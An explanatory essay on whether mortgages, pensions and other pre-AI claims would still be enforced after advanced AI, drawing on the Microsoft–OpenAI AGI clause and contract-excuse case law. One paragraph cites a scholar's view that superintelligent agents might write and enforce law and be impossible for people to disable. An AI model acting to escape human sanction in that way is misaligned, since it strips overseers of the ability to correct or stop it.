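# Would debts, contracts and property from before advanced AI still be enforced after it arrives?

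## What it takes for an old promise to be enforced

A state will, if necessary, force people to respect debts, contracts and property titles. Many of these arrangements last for decades. A thirty-year mortgage signed in 2026 ends in 2056, and a young worker's pension may still be paying out in the 2080s. People who make such arrangements assume that courts, registries and money will keep working roughly as they do now. Advanced AI has made that assumption less safe. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, argues that once AIs outcompete people economically, humanity's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. Others expect a much milder change, with the law adapting to AI as it has to earlier technologies.

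One example is an American woman, aged 41 in 2026, who has three such claims. She has just taken out a thirty-year fixed-rate mortgage and pays $2,000 a month on it. She puts her savings into an index fund, which holds small stakes in hundreds of companies. Her employer has promised her a pension of $2,000 a month from the age of 65, which she will reach in 2050. In that year she will be a debtor under the mortgage, with six years to go, and a creditor under the pension. Through the fund she will be an owner, so nobody will owe her a fixed sum for it, and the value of her holding will depend on what the companies are worth.

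### The five conditions

For all three claims to be enforced in 2050, someone must first be able to show who promised what to whom. The county keeps a record of her mortgage, the company that collects her payments keeps another, and she has a copy. Her ownership of the fund is recorded less directly. If she holds an exchange-traded fund through a broker, the official list of owners will often show only an intermediary (in the United States, usually a nominee called Cede & Co.), and the broker's records connect the shares with her. Much modern property also consists of database entries backed by the power of the state.

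AI already bears on this condition. In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026), which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis, warned finance ministers that the most capable AI models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* compares the warning to a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register. In that scenario, attackers overwrite the financial system's data, repairs take years, and people who no longer trust their account balances rush to withdraw their money. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards don't share the weaknesses.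 But anyone keeping records that must last until 2050 now has a reason to move to those standards soon.

Even with a perfect record of the debt, a creditor needs a debtor who can be found and has something to pay with. Lawyers call a person without seizable assets "judgment-proof". Nolo, a publisher of legal guides, describes such a person as having no cash, no property that a creditor can legally take, and wages too low to be worth claiming. Bankruptcy also stops collection, as the New York Courts warn people who have won a case. The woman's pension depends on her employer, or the money it has set aside, lasting as long as she does. If AI agents take over the employer's line of business, there may be nobody left to pay her pension, even though the promise is still valid.

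If a debtor can pay but refuses, the creditor needs a court to accept the claim. The court may reject it because the creditor waited too long, because the contract broke the law, or because something so unexpected has happened that the judge releases the debtor. If the court accepts the claim, the creditor still has to collect. The Civil Justice Council's *Enforcement* (2025), a review of how creditors collect on court judgments in England and Wales, divides the process into obtaining the judgment and then obtaining the remedy.

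A creditor who wins in court still needs officers to enforce the judgment. California Courts' official guide *How to collect a judgment* says that "the court doesn't collect the money for you." The creditor has to find out where the debtor works and banks, if necessary by asking the court to summon the debtor to answer questions. The creditor then applies for a writ of execution, the order under which a sheriff takes money from the debtor's bank account or wages. California Courts' *How to collect your money* explains that creditors can't take the money themselves. Most civil judgments in California also lapse after ten years unless the creditor renews them, so a judgment from 2026 would need renewing at least twice to be enforceable in 2050.

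A mortgage lender has an easier time because the debt is secured, meaning the lender can take a particular asset, here the house, if the borrower stops paying. In California and many other states, the lender can have the house sold without a lawsuit. It still needs a court order and a sheriff to remove a borrower who won't leave.

Enforcement doesn't work especially well even now. The Civil Justice Council, repeating a judge's verdict from 2015, called it a "seriously weak" part of what the civil courts provide, and blamed underfunding for delays in hearings, orders and bailiffs' work. Many debtors also have nothing to pay with. In January 2024, 5.9 million adults in the United Kingdom, or 11%, had no disposable income. Any forecast for 2050 should start from this baseline, in which many valid debts already go unpaid.

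The last condition is that the government is willing to leave the terms alone. A legislature can suspend the collection of debts, reduce them, cancel them, or change the money in which people may pay them. It can also leave the contract unchanged and tax the proceeds. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys proposals for taxes on capital, computing power, robots, land and wealth, among other things. Under some of these, the woman could own the same shares in 2050 but owe much of the gain in tax.

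### Which conditions AI could disturb

The answer depends on what "advanced AI" means, and people use three terms for it that don't measure the same thing.

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term *transformative AI* for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a higher bar than it sounds. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. To explain it, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

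*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. The exact threshold varies. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), sets it at doing most economically valuable work at least as well as humans do.

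*Superintelligence* means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues have in mind a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

AGI needn't disrupt much just by existing. An AI that can do an accountant's job doesn't stop any accountant from paying a mortgage while it remains in a laboratory. It therefore helps to distinguish, as Sarma and colleagues do, between the existence of a capability, its deployment by firms, and the transformation of society that may follow. Debtors' ability to pay comes under strain when firms deploy the capability. Transformative AI would put a large part of the population under this strain at once. That would threaten the fifth condition, because a legislature facing millions of voters who can't pay has a strong reason to change the terms.

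Superintelligence could also change the courts and the officers who enforce promises. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as being subject to it, and says they might produce new rules faster than any human could learn them. Such agents may be hard to sanction. A sheriff has power over a debtor because the sheriff can take something away, but Kolt notes that people may be unable in practice to disable an agent more capable than they are. On the other hand, AI could make enforcement stricter. Kolt considers "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents detect and penalise even the smallest breach. If that happened, a mortgage lender would collect more reliably than any lender does today.

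Sarma and colleagues report a large 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, three years before the woman retires. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Small changes in the wording of such questions move the results by ten years or more, and nearly all kinds of forecasts have moved earlier since the survey. When the RAND report came out, some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. The mortgage would still be running at all of these dates except 2116.

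### Six outcomes

"Debts won't matter after AGI" is a claim one hears, and it could mean several quite different things. At least six outcomes are possible for an old promise:

1. The state enforces it as written. The woman pays her last instalment in 2056, and her pension arrives every month.
2. The state enforces it as written, but the money has lost nearly all its value. Her pension arrives every month and buys lunch.
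3. A court excuses the debtor. The judge applies existing law to one contract and leaves everyone else's alone.
4. A legislature rewrites the terms, usually for a whole class of debts or property at once.
5. A new authority repudiates the claim, which is to say that it openly refuses to recognise it, as a revolutionary government might.
6. The question is moot, because the parties are dead or gone, or because no economy remains in which the payment would mean anything.

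These differences matter to someone deciding what to do. In the second outcome, the woman still has to pay on time, and if she stops because she has heard that debts won't matter, she loses the house. In the fourth, what she owes depends on which debts the legislature relieves, since relief for mortgages does nothing for student loans. Repudiation can resemble mootness, but it leaves the house standing with somebody living in it, so some people gain. Different outcomes can also apply to the same person's debts and claims. A lender might collect from her in full in the same year that her employer's pension fund fails.

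Heavy taxation fits the list badly. It sits somewhere between the first outcome and the fourth.

### Nominal and real value

The second outcome arises because most debts are *nominal*, meaning the contract fixes the number of dollars owed, regardless of what they will buy. The *real value* of a payment is what it will buy, calculated by dividing the payment by (1 + inflation rate)^years. With inflation at 3% a year, the woman's $2,000 payment in 2050 will buy what $984 buys in 2026. At 10% a year, prices rise almost tenfold in 24 years (1.10²⁴ ≈ 9.85), and the payment will buy what $203 buys now. This helps her greatly as a borrower but hurts her badly as a pensioner, because her pension is also $2,000 a month and shrinks by the same factor.

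Fast economic growth is a different matter, although people often talk as if it would melt debts away in the same fashion. Suppose that she earns $6,000 a month in 2026, and compare four versions of 2050:

| | Her monthly income in 2050 | Share of it that the mortgage takes | What the $2,000 buys, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% inflation; her pay keeps up with prices | $59,098 | 3.4% | $203 |
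| No inflation; the economy grows 10% a year and her income grows with it | $59,098 | 3.4% | $2,000 |
| No inflation; the economy grows 10% a year and her income stays flat | $6,000 | 33% | $2,000 |
| No inflation; the economy grows 10% a year and her income halves | $3,000 | 67% | $2,000 |

In the last three rows, the economy is nearly ten times larger and the debt has kept its full real value. Growth makes the debt easier to repay only if it raises her income. If AI made goods so cheap that prices fell by 2% a year, the burden would grow, because her payment in 2050 would buy what about $3,250 buys today.

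The bottom two rows are a serious possibility. Growiec and colleagues expect transformative AI to speed up growth while wages shrink as a share of income, and they think most of the gains may go to a narrow group unless governments redistribute them. Economists disagree about what will happen to wages. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the models, including one by Korinek and Suh in which wages can rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI, and concludes that the results depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions. Her index fund would offset part of a fall in wages if it holds the companies that gain. Most people own little stock. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for ownership of public shares in the United States is above 0.9, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything.

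### From small disruptions to large ones

Some people expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, giving courts, lenders and legislatures time to adjust old claims piece by piece. Others think AI could outpace human institutions within months or a few years, and that old claims would then survive only if whoever held power chose to honour them.

No society has yet been through the arrival of advanced AI, so the evidence has to come from smaller or older upheavals, ordered here from least to most by how much of the legal system gave way. The first is a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI that named AGI as a trigger. The law itself stayed the same, and any dispute was between the two companies. In the next cases, courts released a party from a single contract. The governments of Germany in the 1920s and the United States in the 1930s went further and changed the terms of private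 debts across whole economies. The abolition of American slavery ended a kind of property altogether. Russia's new rulers after 1917 refused to pay the debts of the state they had overthrown. AI systems that judge disputes or own property would be a greater change than any of these, and history offers only partial parallels for them.

The ranking is useful because when one condition fails and the other four hold, we can see what that condition contributed and who bore the loss when it failed. In a revolution all five fail together, so the causes are much harder to separate. The ranking covers only law, though, and savers can lose everything they have even in a country that keeps its courts, its registries and every word of its contracts.

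## A contract written around AGI: Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 to 2026, some of Microsoft's most valuable rights to the technology of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, depended on AGI not having arrived. No court had to decide whether it had. The companies rewrote the terms several times, and in April 2026 they stopped tying payments to AGI. During those years the courts were open, both companies had money, and no legislature interfered. The contract was weak on the first condition for enforcing a promise, which is being able to show who promised what to whom. It was in writing, but its central term, AGI, had no agreed meaning.

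### "Pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. The deal did not cover AGI. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, with the mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and selling AGI to one company would have been hard to reconcile with that mission.

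The contract therefore had to define AGI. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page document defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

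A judge would have struggled to apply the sentence, though it works well enough as a mission statement. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. "Economically valuable" is also circular if a court measures value by prices. AI that does a task cheaply lowers the market price of that task, so the threshold would become harder to reach as AI improved. OpenAI's July announcement described AGI differently, as a system that would master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. A system that had mastered physics, law and medicine but couldn't lay bricks or wash a patient would meet that description, but might not meet the contract's.

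Accounts differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, says that AGI would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void". *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes a narrower loss. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property that was exclusive except for OpenAI's own use, but it left out certain property relating to AGI. On that description, Microsoft would have kept its rights to the older models but had none to the AGI model.

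Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI stood to gain from deciding early, and Microsoft couldn't vote against the decision. The regulator found that Microsoft had never used its early right to appoint a director of the nonprofit, and that the 2023 agreements no longer included that right. If OpenAI had declared AGI and Microsoft had disagreed, Microsoft's main remedy would have been to sue and ask a judge to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant.

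### Capped returns and a warning about money

Microsoft was an investor as well as a licensee, and OpenAI's investors had unusual terms. In March 2019 OpenAI had introduced a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Each investor could earn up to an agreed multiple of the money they put in, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, however much OpenAI came to be worth. Investors also signed an agreement that the charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake.

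Unlike an ordinary share, a capped stake that has reached its cap is worth a fixed number of dollars, so inflation reduces its real value, as it does for a nominal debt.

Later paperwork for investors in OpenAI's holding company advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". According to another part of the warning, quoted in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash. The cap limited what investors could receive, but OpenAI didn't promise that they would receive anything. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion by the end of 2024.

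In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined how this arrangement might end (quoted in Willison, 2023). In his scenario, the board sends the investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". The investors complain, but it "is what they agreed to", and they have no legal recourse. OpenAI's superintelligence then solves humanity's problems so thoroughly that nobody lacks anything or needs a Microsoft product, and capitalism ends.

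In this story, OpenAI pays its investors everything it promised, but they no longer need to buy anything. The money is about as useless as the pension that buys only lunch, though the cause is abundance rather than inflation. This does investors little harm, because they share in the abundance along with everyone else. They would have more to complain about if AI made most goods nearly free while a few things, such as land in good places, stayed scarce. Money would still matter then, and investors with capped returns would be bidding against owners with no cap.

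### The $100 billion test

The companies replaced their agreements in 2021 and 2023. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the 2023 version contained a financial test. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the charter-style definition, so a system would have to pass both tests.

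So AGI now meant, in part, that OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay its early investors up to their caps. This was easier to check than the charter's wording, since accountants can count profits. But the reported test was about the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI could have used a forecast to argue that it had passed before it earned any of the money. The test could also have missed a system that was better than people at nearly everything. If several companies had built equally good systems, competition might have pushed prices so low that none of the systems ever earned $100 billion for anyone.

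Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* overstated the case in concluding that, given how unprofitable OpenAI was, the partnership would now last "basically forever". According to the regulator's decision, the main 2023 agreement would end in 2030 in any case. Thurrott also took the figure to be annual profit, whereas The Information described a total. But OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so if the test had required profits already earned, the contract would almost certainly have run out before OpenAI met it.

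Even so, Microsoft reportedly worried in 2025 that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. The worry makes sense if OpenAI itself judged how much its systems could earn.

### From a panel to fixed dates

In September 2025 Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced a non-binding memorandum on new terms, and a binding agreement followed on 28 October. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but OpenAI (2025) said an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. Under the agreement, Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to pursue a stated mission, and received a stake of about 27%. The caps also ended, and OpenAI's *Our structure* says all holders now own the same ordinary stock.

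Microsoft would also have lost less from AGI than before, because its licence to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. A declaration of AGI by OpenAI would apparently even have helped Microsoft, by lifting limits on the computing power it could use to build AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property.

The panel would decide whether AGI had been reached, but the companies hadn't said who would sit on it or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Experts disagree about AGI at least as much as lawyers would, so the choice of members could have determined the result in advance. Neither chief executive seemed attached to the term. Altman had called it "not a super useful term" in August, The Decoder reports. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed AGI milestones as "senseless benchmark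 hacking", in the wording of The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, and preferred to look for 10% growth in the world economy.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funders, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said jointly that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment to the contract under which its payments to Microsoft continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

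| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Sharing of revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft no longer pays |
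| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Through any cloud |

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison, Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, and the technology site The Verge all take the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applies. Under these terms, OpenAI can't end its payments by declaring AGI. The companies could still disagree about how much revenue OpenAI had or whether it had reached the cap, but courts routinely handle such disputes.

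Neither company appears to have announced another amendment since April. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, wrote in June that the companies had just rewritten their "prenup", leaving Microsoft free to compete with OpenAI. This probably refers to the April terms, though Microsoft had already been free to pursue AGI on its own since October 2025.

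Fixed dates don't reduce the risk that the debtor runs out of money. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter ending 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft had also disclosed $625 billion in unfulfilled cloud orders, and Foley notes that 45% of this came from OpenAI's commitments. That is about $281 billion owed by a company whose path to profit some investors doubted.

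### Bad drafting or bargaining power?

One lesson is that AGI is a bad trigger for a contract. Over seven years the companies tried a definition in words, then a sum of money, then a panel. They ended with dates and a cap, which a judge can check against a calendar and a set of accounts. In their April announcement, they similarly promised "greater predictability".

But bargaining power could also explain this history. While OpenAI alone could declare AGI, the term's vagueness was useful to it, and Fortune describes the power to declare AGI as possible leverage over Microsoft. By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for its restructuring. Investors in two funding rounds had reportedly gained the right to take back tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. Microsoft gave its support in the same agreement that took away OpenAI's sole power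 to declare AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* presents this change as a move to shared control.

In 2026 OpenAI wanted to sell through other companies' clouds. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and distribute OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, and Foley recalls that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the arrangement. The April amendment allowed OpenAI to sell through other clouds. In return, Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI and secured payments that wouldn't end early if AGI arrived.

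The wish for a stock listing may also have influenced the terms. Buyers of OpenAI's shares would want to know how long it had to pay Microsoft, and "until a panel verifies AGI" is very hard to price. The Information reported that Amazon's contribution could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI, so a listing was under discussion. The April announcement doesn't mention one, though, so its influence on the terms is a guess.

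The February joint statement is good evidence for the bargaining explanation. If both companies had found the clause unworkable, they would have had little reason to reaffirm it and then drop it two months later as part of a larger trade. The reported condition in Amazon's deal also supports that explanation, because it put AGI back into a new contract when Microsoft and OpenAI already had seven years' experience of the problem. The condition doesn't seem to have delayed the investment for long. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon had completed all of it by 31 July.

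Bargaining probably explains when the clause was removed and what each side got in return, but it explains less well why the clause gave OpenAI leverage. That leverage came from the drafting, which left neither company able to predict how a court would treat a declaration of AGI. If the contract had instead ended Microsoft's rights once OpenAI's audited profits passed a stated figure, OpenAI could not have used the clause as a threat until then.

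The new terms also abandoned the purpose of the old clause, in which OpenAI had kept AGI out of the licence so that no single company would own its benefits. If the October terms on post-AGI models carry over, Microsoft can now sell an AGI that OpenAI builds in 2028, but would need a new agreement for one built in 2033. People who bet on AGI often use a date because it is easy to apply, but a date can come too early or too late for the event the parties cared about.

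OpenAI's restructuring contains a possible compromise, which is to use a measurable condition in place of AGI. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and a warrant that will give it significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The share price can be checked without defining AGI, but it is an imperfect substitute. A tenfold rise over 15 years takes growth of about 16.6% a year, and inflation at that rate could produce it with no real gain, unless the warrant adjusts for inflation.

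Most household contracts resemble the April terms. The 41-year-old borrower's thirty-year mortgage sets out 360 monthly payments and a final date, and it doesn't mention AI. If AGI arrived tomorrow, she would have no clause to invoke and would have to persuade a judge that the world had changed so much that the law should release her.

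## When courts excuse a contract because the world has changed

The judge could release her only under a legal rule for events the contract doesn't cover. English and American law have two main ones. *Frustration* ends a contract when an unexpected event destroys its purpose, and *impracticability* releases a party when such an event makes the promised performance extremely burdensome. Several continental European countries also let a judge adjust the terms, usually under a rule called *hardship*. The parties can also include a *force majeure* clause, which lists events that will excuse them.

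Few contracts seem to have a clause about AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports finding few AI-specific terms in a search of more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023, although their drafters had more reason than most lawyers to think about AI. A dispute about AI and an older contract would therefore usually fall under the general rules on changed circumstances, which courts apply sparingly. Schwartz's *A COVID-19 Quandary* (2021) describes one of these rules, the doctrine of frustration, as historically marginal in contract law.

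### A coronation and a canal

C. S. Henry agreed to pay £75 to use Paul Krell's flat in Pall Mall, London, on 26 and 27 June 1902, so that he could watch Edward VII's coronation processions from the windows. He paid a £25 deposit. The king fell ill, the processions didn't take place, and Krell sued for the remaining £50. Henry could still have used the flat, and the written agreement didn't mention a coronation. But in *Krell v. Henry* (1903), the Court of Appeal ruled that Henry didn't have to pay the £50, because the judges inferred from the circumstances that both men had made the agreement assuming there would be a procession. Henry had also asked for his deposit back but withdrew that claim, so Krell kept the £25.

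Courts were much less generous when the Suez Canal closed. Egypt nationalised the canal company in July 1956, and on 2 November, after Israel, Britain and France had invaded, Egypt blocked the canal with sunken ships. A month before the closure, the shipping company Transatlantic had agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for the United States government for $305,843. Its ship had to go round the Cape of Good Hope, which added about 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage and $43,972 to the cost. Transatlantic asked the government for the difference, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966). The ship and crew could make the longer voyage, the wheat could withstand it, and an extra cost of 14% was not enough to excuse the contract.

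In *Tsakiroglou & Co Ltd v Noblee Thorl GmbH* (1962), sellers in Khartoum had promised to ship 300 tons of groundnuts to Hamburg for £15,000. The Suez Canal closed in November 1956, and the route round the Cape of Good Hope was 11,137 miles instead of 4,386. Shipping had cost about £7.50 a ton, and carriers added a surcharge of 25% in November and 100% from mid-December. Even the higher surcharge would have added only £2,250 to the sellers' costs. The sellers shipped nothing and declared the contract over. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the longer voyage was not fundamentally different from what they had promised, and they had to pay £5,625 in damages.

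Both sides in the groundnut case had expected the ship to use the canal, just as Krell and Henry had expected a procession. The cases differ because the groundnuts could reach Hamburg by another route, whereas nothing could replace the procession.

### Westinghouse's two broken promises

In the 1960s and early 1970s, Westinghouse sold nuclear reactors to American utilities and, to win orders, promised to supply them with uranium for years at agreed prices. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 9* recounts that uranium had cost $6 to $8 a pound for over a decade, and that in 1972 Westinghouse stopped buying uranium in advance for these contracts. The price then rose from $6 to about $41 in roughly three years, according to the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (1976). *Uranium Industry 1976 and Its Problems* reports that Westinghouse was short at least 65 million pounds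 of the uranium it had promised to 27 utilities at an average of $9.50 a pound. The company stood to lose about $2 billion.

In September 1975 Westinghouse told its utility customers that the law excused it from performing its contracts. It relied on section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted for sales of goods. The section protects a seller if an event has made performance impracticable and both sides had assumed that the event wouldn't happen. Westinghouse blamed the Arab oil embargo and government policies. In October 1978 Judge Robert Merhige ruled that it hadn't proved its case. He also told the utilities that they deserved far less than they were claiming, and urged everyone to settle, which they did. Westinghouse lost $74 million in 1979, mostly because of the settlements, after making $243 million the year before.

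So even a fourfold rise in cost may not excuse a seller. A seller who agrees to a fixed price accepts the risk that costs will rise, and Westinghouse had chosen not to protect itself against that risk.

Westinghouse did better with another promise to one of the same customers. The Fourth Circuit excused it from that promise in *Florida Power & Light Company v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1987). In 1966 Westinghouse had agreed to let Florida Power & Light choose who would dispose of the spent fuel from its reactors for ten years, and the utility chose Westinghouse. Both companies assumed that a plant would reprocess the fuel, extracting the reusable uranium and plutonium. The government had promised in 1957 to reprocess fuel itself if no private plant would do so on reasonable terms. But by 1975 no plant was available to Westinghouse, and in 1977 President Carter deferred commercial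 reprocessing indefinitely. Westinghouse had expected to make $18 million to $20 million from the spent fuel and would instead have lost at least $80 million on storage.

That was a small sum beside the $2 billion at stake over uranium, so the size of the loss can't explain why the two cases ended differently. Uranium was on sale throughout, though at a painfully high price. For the spent fuel, the only method the parties had planned on was no longer available, and the court saw no alternative like the route round the Cape. The court ruled in 1987, twelve years after Westinghouse failed to collect the fuel. If AI changed an industry within months, its companies might have to decide whether to keep paying long before a court ruled on whether they had to.

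### A price that a judge rewrote

In 1967 the aluminium producer ALCOA agreed to smelt aluminium for Essex, a maker of wire, until the end of 1983. The price started at 15 cents a pound, of which three cents covered ALCOA's non-labour costs and rose with an official index of wholesale prices. ALCOA had designed this arrangement with help from the economist Alan Greenspan. Then oil prices and pollution controls pushed up the cost of electricity. By 1978 the index had roughly doubled, but ALCOA's non-labour costs were 5.7 times as high as in 1967. ALCOA was losing more than ten cents on each pound and expected to lose over $75 million before the contract ended. Essex was reselling some of the metal for about twice what it had paid.

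In *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc.* (1980), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania set a new price meant to leave ALCOA a profit of about a cent a pound. The judge accepted that the parties had foreseen the index diverging from ALCOA's costs by about three cents a pound either way, but not a gap as large as the one that occurred. ALCOA had at least tried to protect itself against rising costs, which Westinghouse had stopped doing.

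The decision is still hard to reconcile with the others. By the court's yearly figures, ALCOA had made about $25 million on the contract up to 1975 and had since lost about $12 million, so it still had a net profit at the end of 1978. The judge was mainly protecting it from future losses he expected. American courts have rarely followed his decision.

### What a party has to prove

O’Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a 2019 guide to writing agreements that could survive the arrival of advanced AI, sets out the American rules. He takes them from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an unofficial but influential summary of the law. Someone who wants to be released has to prove roughly four things:

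1. An event occurred, and the contract rested on the basic assumption that it wouldn't. The classic examples are the death of a person whom the contract depends on, the destruction of something it requires, and a new law that forbids performance. A change in market prices usually doesn't count.
2. The person asking for release didn't cause the event.
3. Neither the contract nor the circumstances put the risk on that person. Courts sometimes ask who could more easily have insured against it. The D.C. Circuit thought that a shipowner was better placed than its customer to insure against war.
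4. The event made performance impracticable or defeated the main purpose of the contract. A deal that has merely become unprofitable doesn't qualify.

The Restatement illustrates the last point with a man who rents a petrol station. New traffic rules reduce his business so much that he can run the station only at a substantial loss. He still owes the rent, because he can still run a petrol station. By contrast, a hotel owner who pays a country club $1,000 a month to admit hotel guests can stop paying if the hotel burns down.

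English courts reach similar results by asking whether events have made performance radically different from what the parties agreed. In both England and the United States, a judge who excuses a party will normally end the contract. ALCOA, where the court set a new price instead, is a rare exception.

A force majeure clause can widen or narrow these excuses. *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout*, a 2026 note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that New York courts excuse a party only if the clause specifically includes the event, while Delaware courts are more willing to enforce broad wording. California courts may accept an event that the clause leaves out if nobody could have foreseen it at signing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Including a clause may also stop a party from relying on frustration or impracticability at all. A company that wrongly declares force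 majeure may break the contract by doing so.

Quinn Emanuel's note deals with AI as a cause of shortages, mainly of memory chips for data centres. A supplier will struggle to use a shortage as an excuse for not performing a contract if the shortage was already well known when it signed.

### Judges who may change the terms

German and French judges can change a contract's terms, which Judge Merhige could not do. Section 313 of the German Civil Code grew out of the courts' response to the inflation of the 1920s. It lets a party demand new terms if the circumstances on which the contract was based have changed seriously and the parties would have agreed to something else had they foreseen the change. It must also be unreasonable to hold that party to the old terms, given how the contract and the law distribute the risk. If new terms wouldn't work, the party can withdraw.

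Article 1195 of the French Civil Code, in force since 2016, lets a party ask to renegotiate a contract if a change that was unforeseeable at signing makes performance excessively costly for them and they hadn't accepted that risk. They have to keep performing in the meantime. If the talks fail, a judge can eventually revise or end the contract. The parties can agree in advance that the article won't apply.

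The practical difference may be smaller than it looks. Judge Merhige had no power to set a new uranium price, so he pressed the parties until they agreed on one. German and French law also respect the division of risk in the contract, and a German judge might well have ruled that Westinghouse had taken the risk of a price rise and had to bear the loss. But creditors under these laws face one more uncertainty, because a court can partly excuse the debtor.

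### Ten years of human translation

Suppose that in January 2026 a farm machinery maker agrees to buy two million words of human translation a year for ten years, at 15 cents a word, so that its manuals are available in twenty languages. By 2030 farmers ask an AI about their machines in their own language, and nobody opens the translated manuals. The company still has to pay $1.8 million over the remaining six years.

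The company can't plead impracticability, because paying $300,000 a year is no harder than before. It would have to argue frustration, and it has a decent case that both sides assumed farmers would need the manuals. This looks more like Krell, where the procession was cancelled, than like the cases where ships had to take the longer route round Africa. But if the company itself gave farmers the AI, it helped cause the event it complains of.

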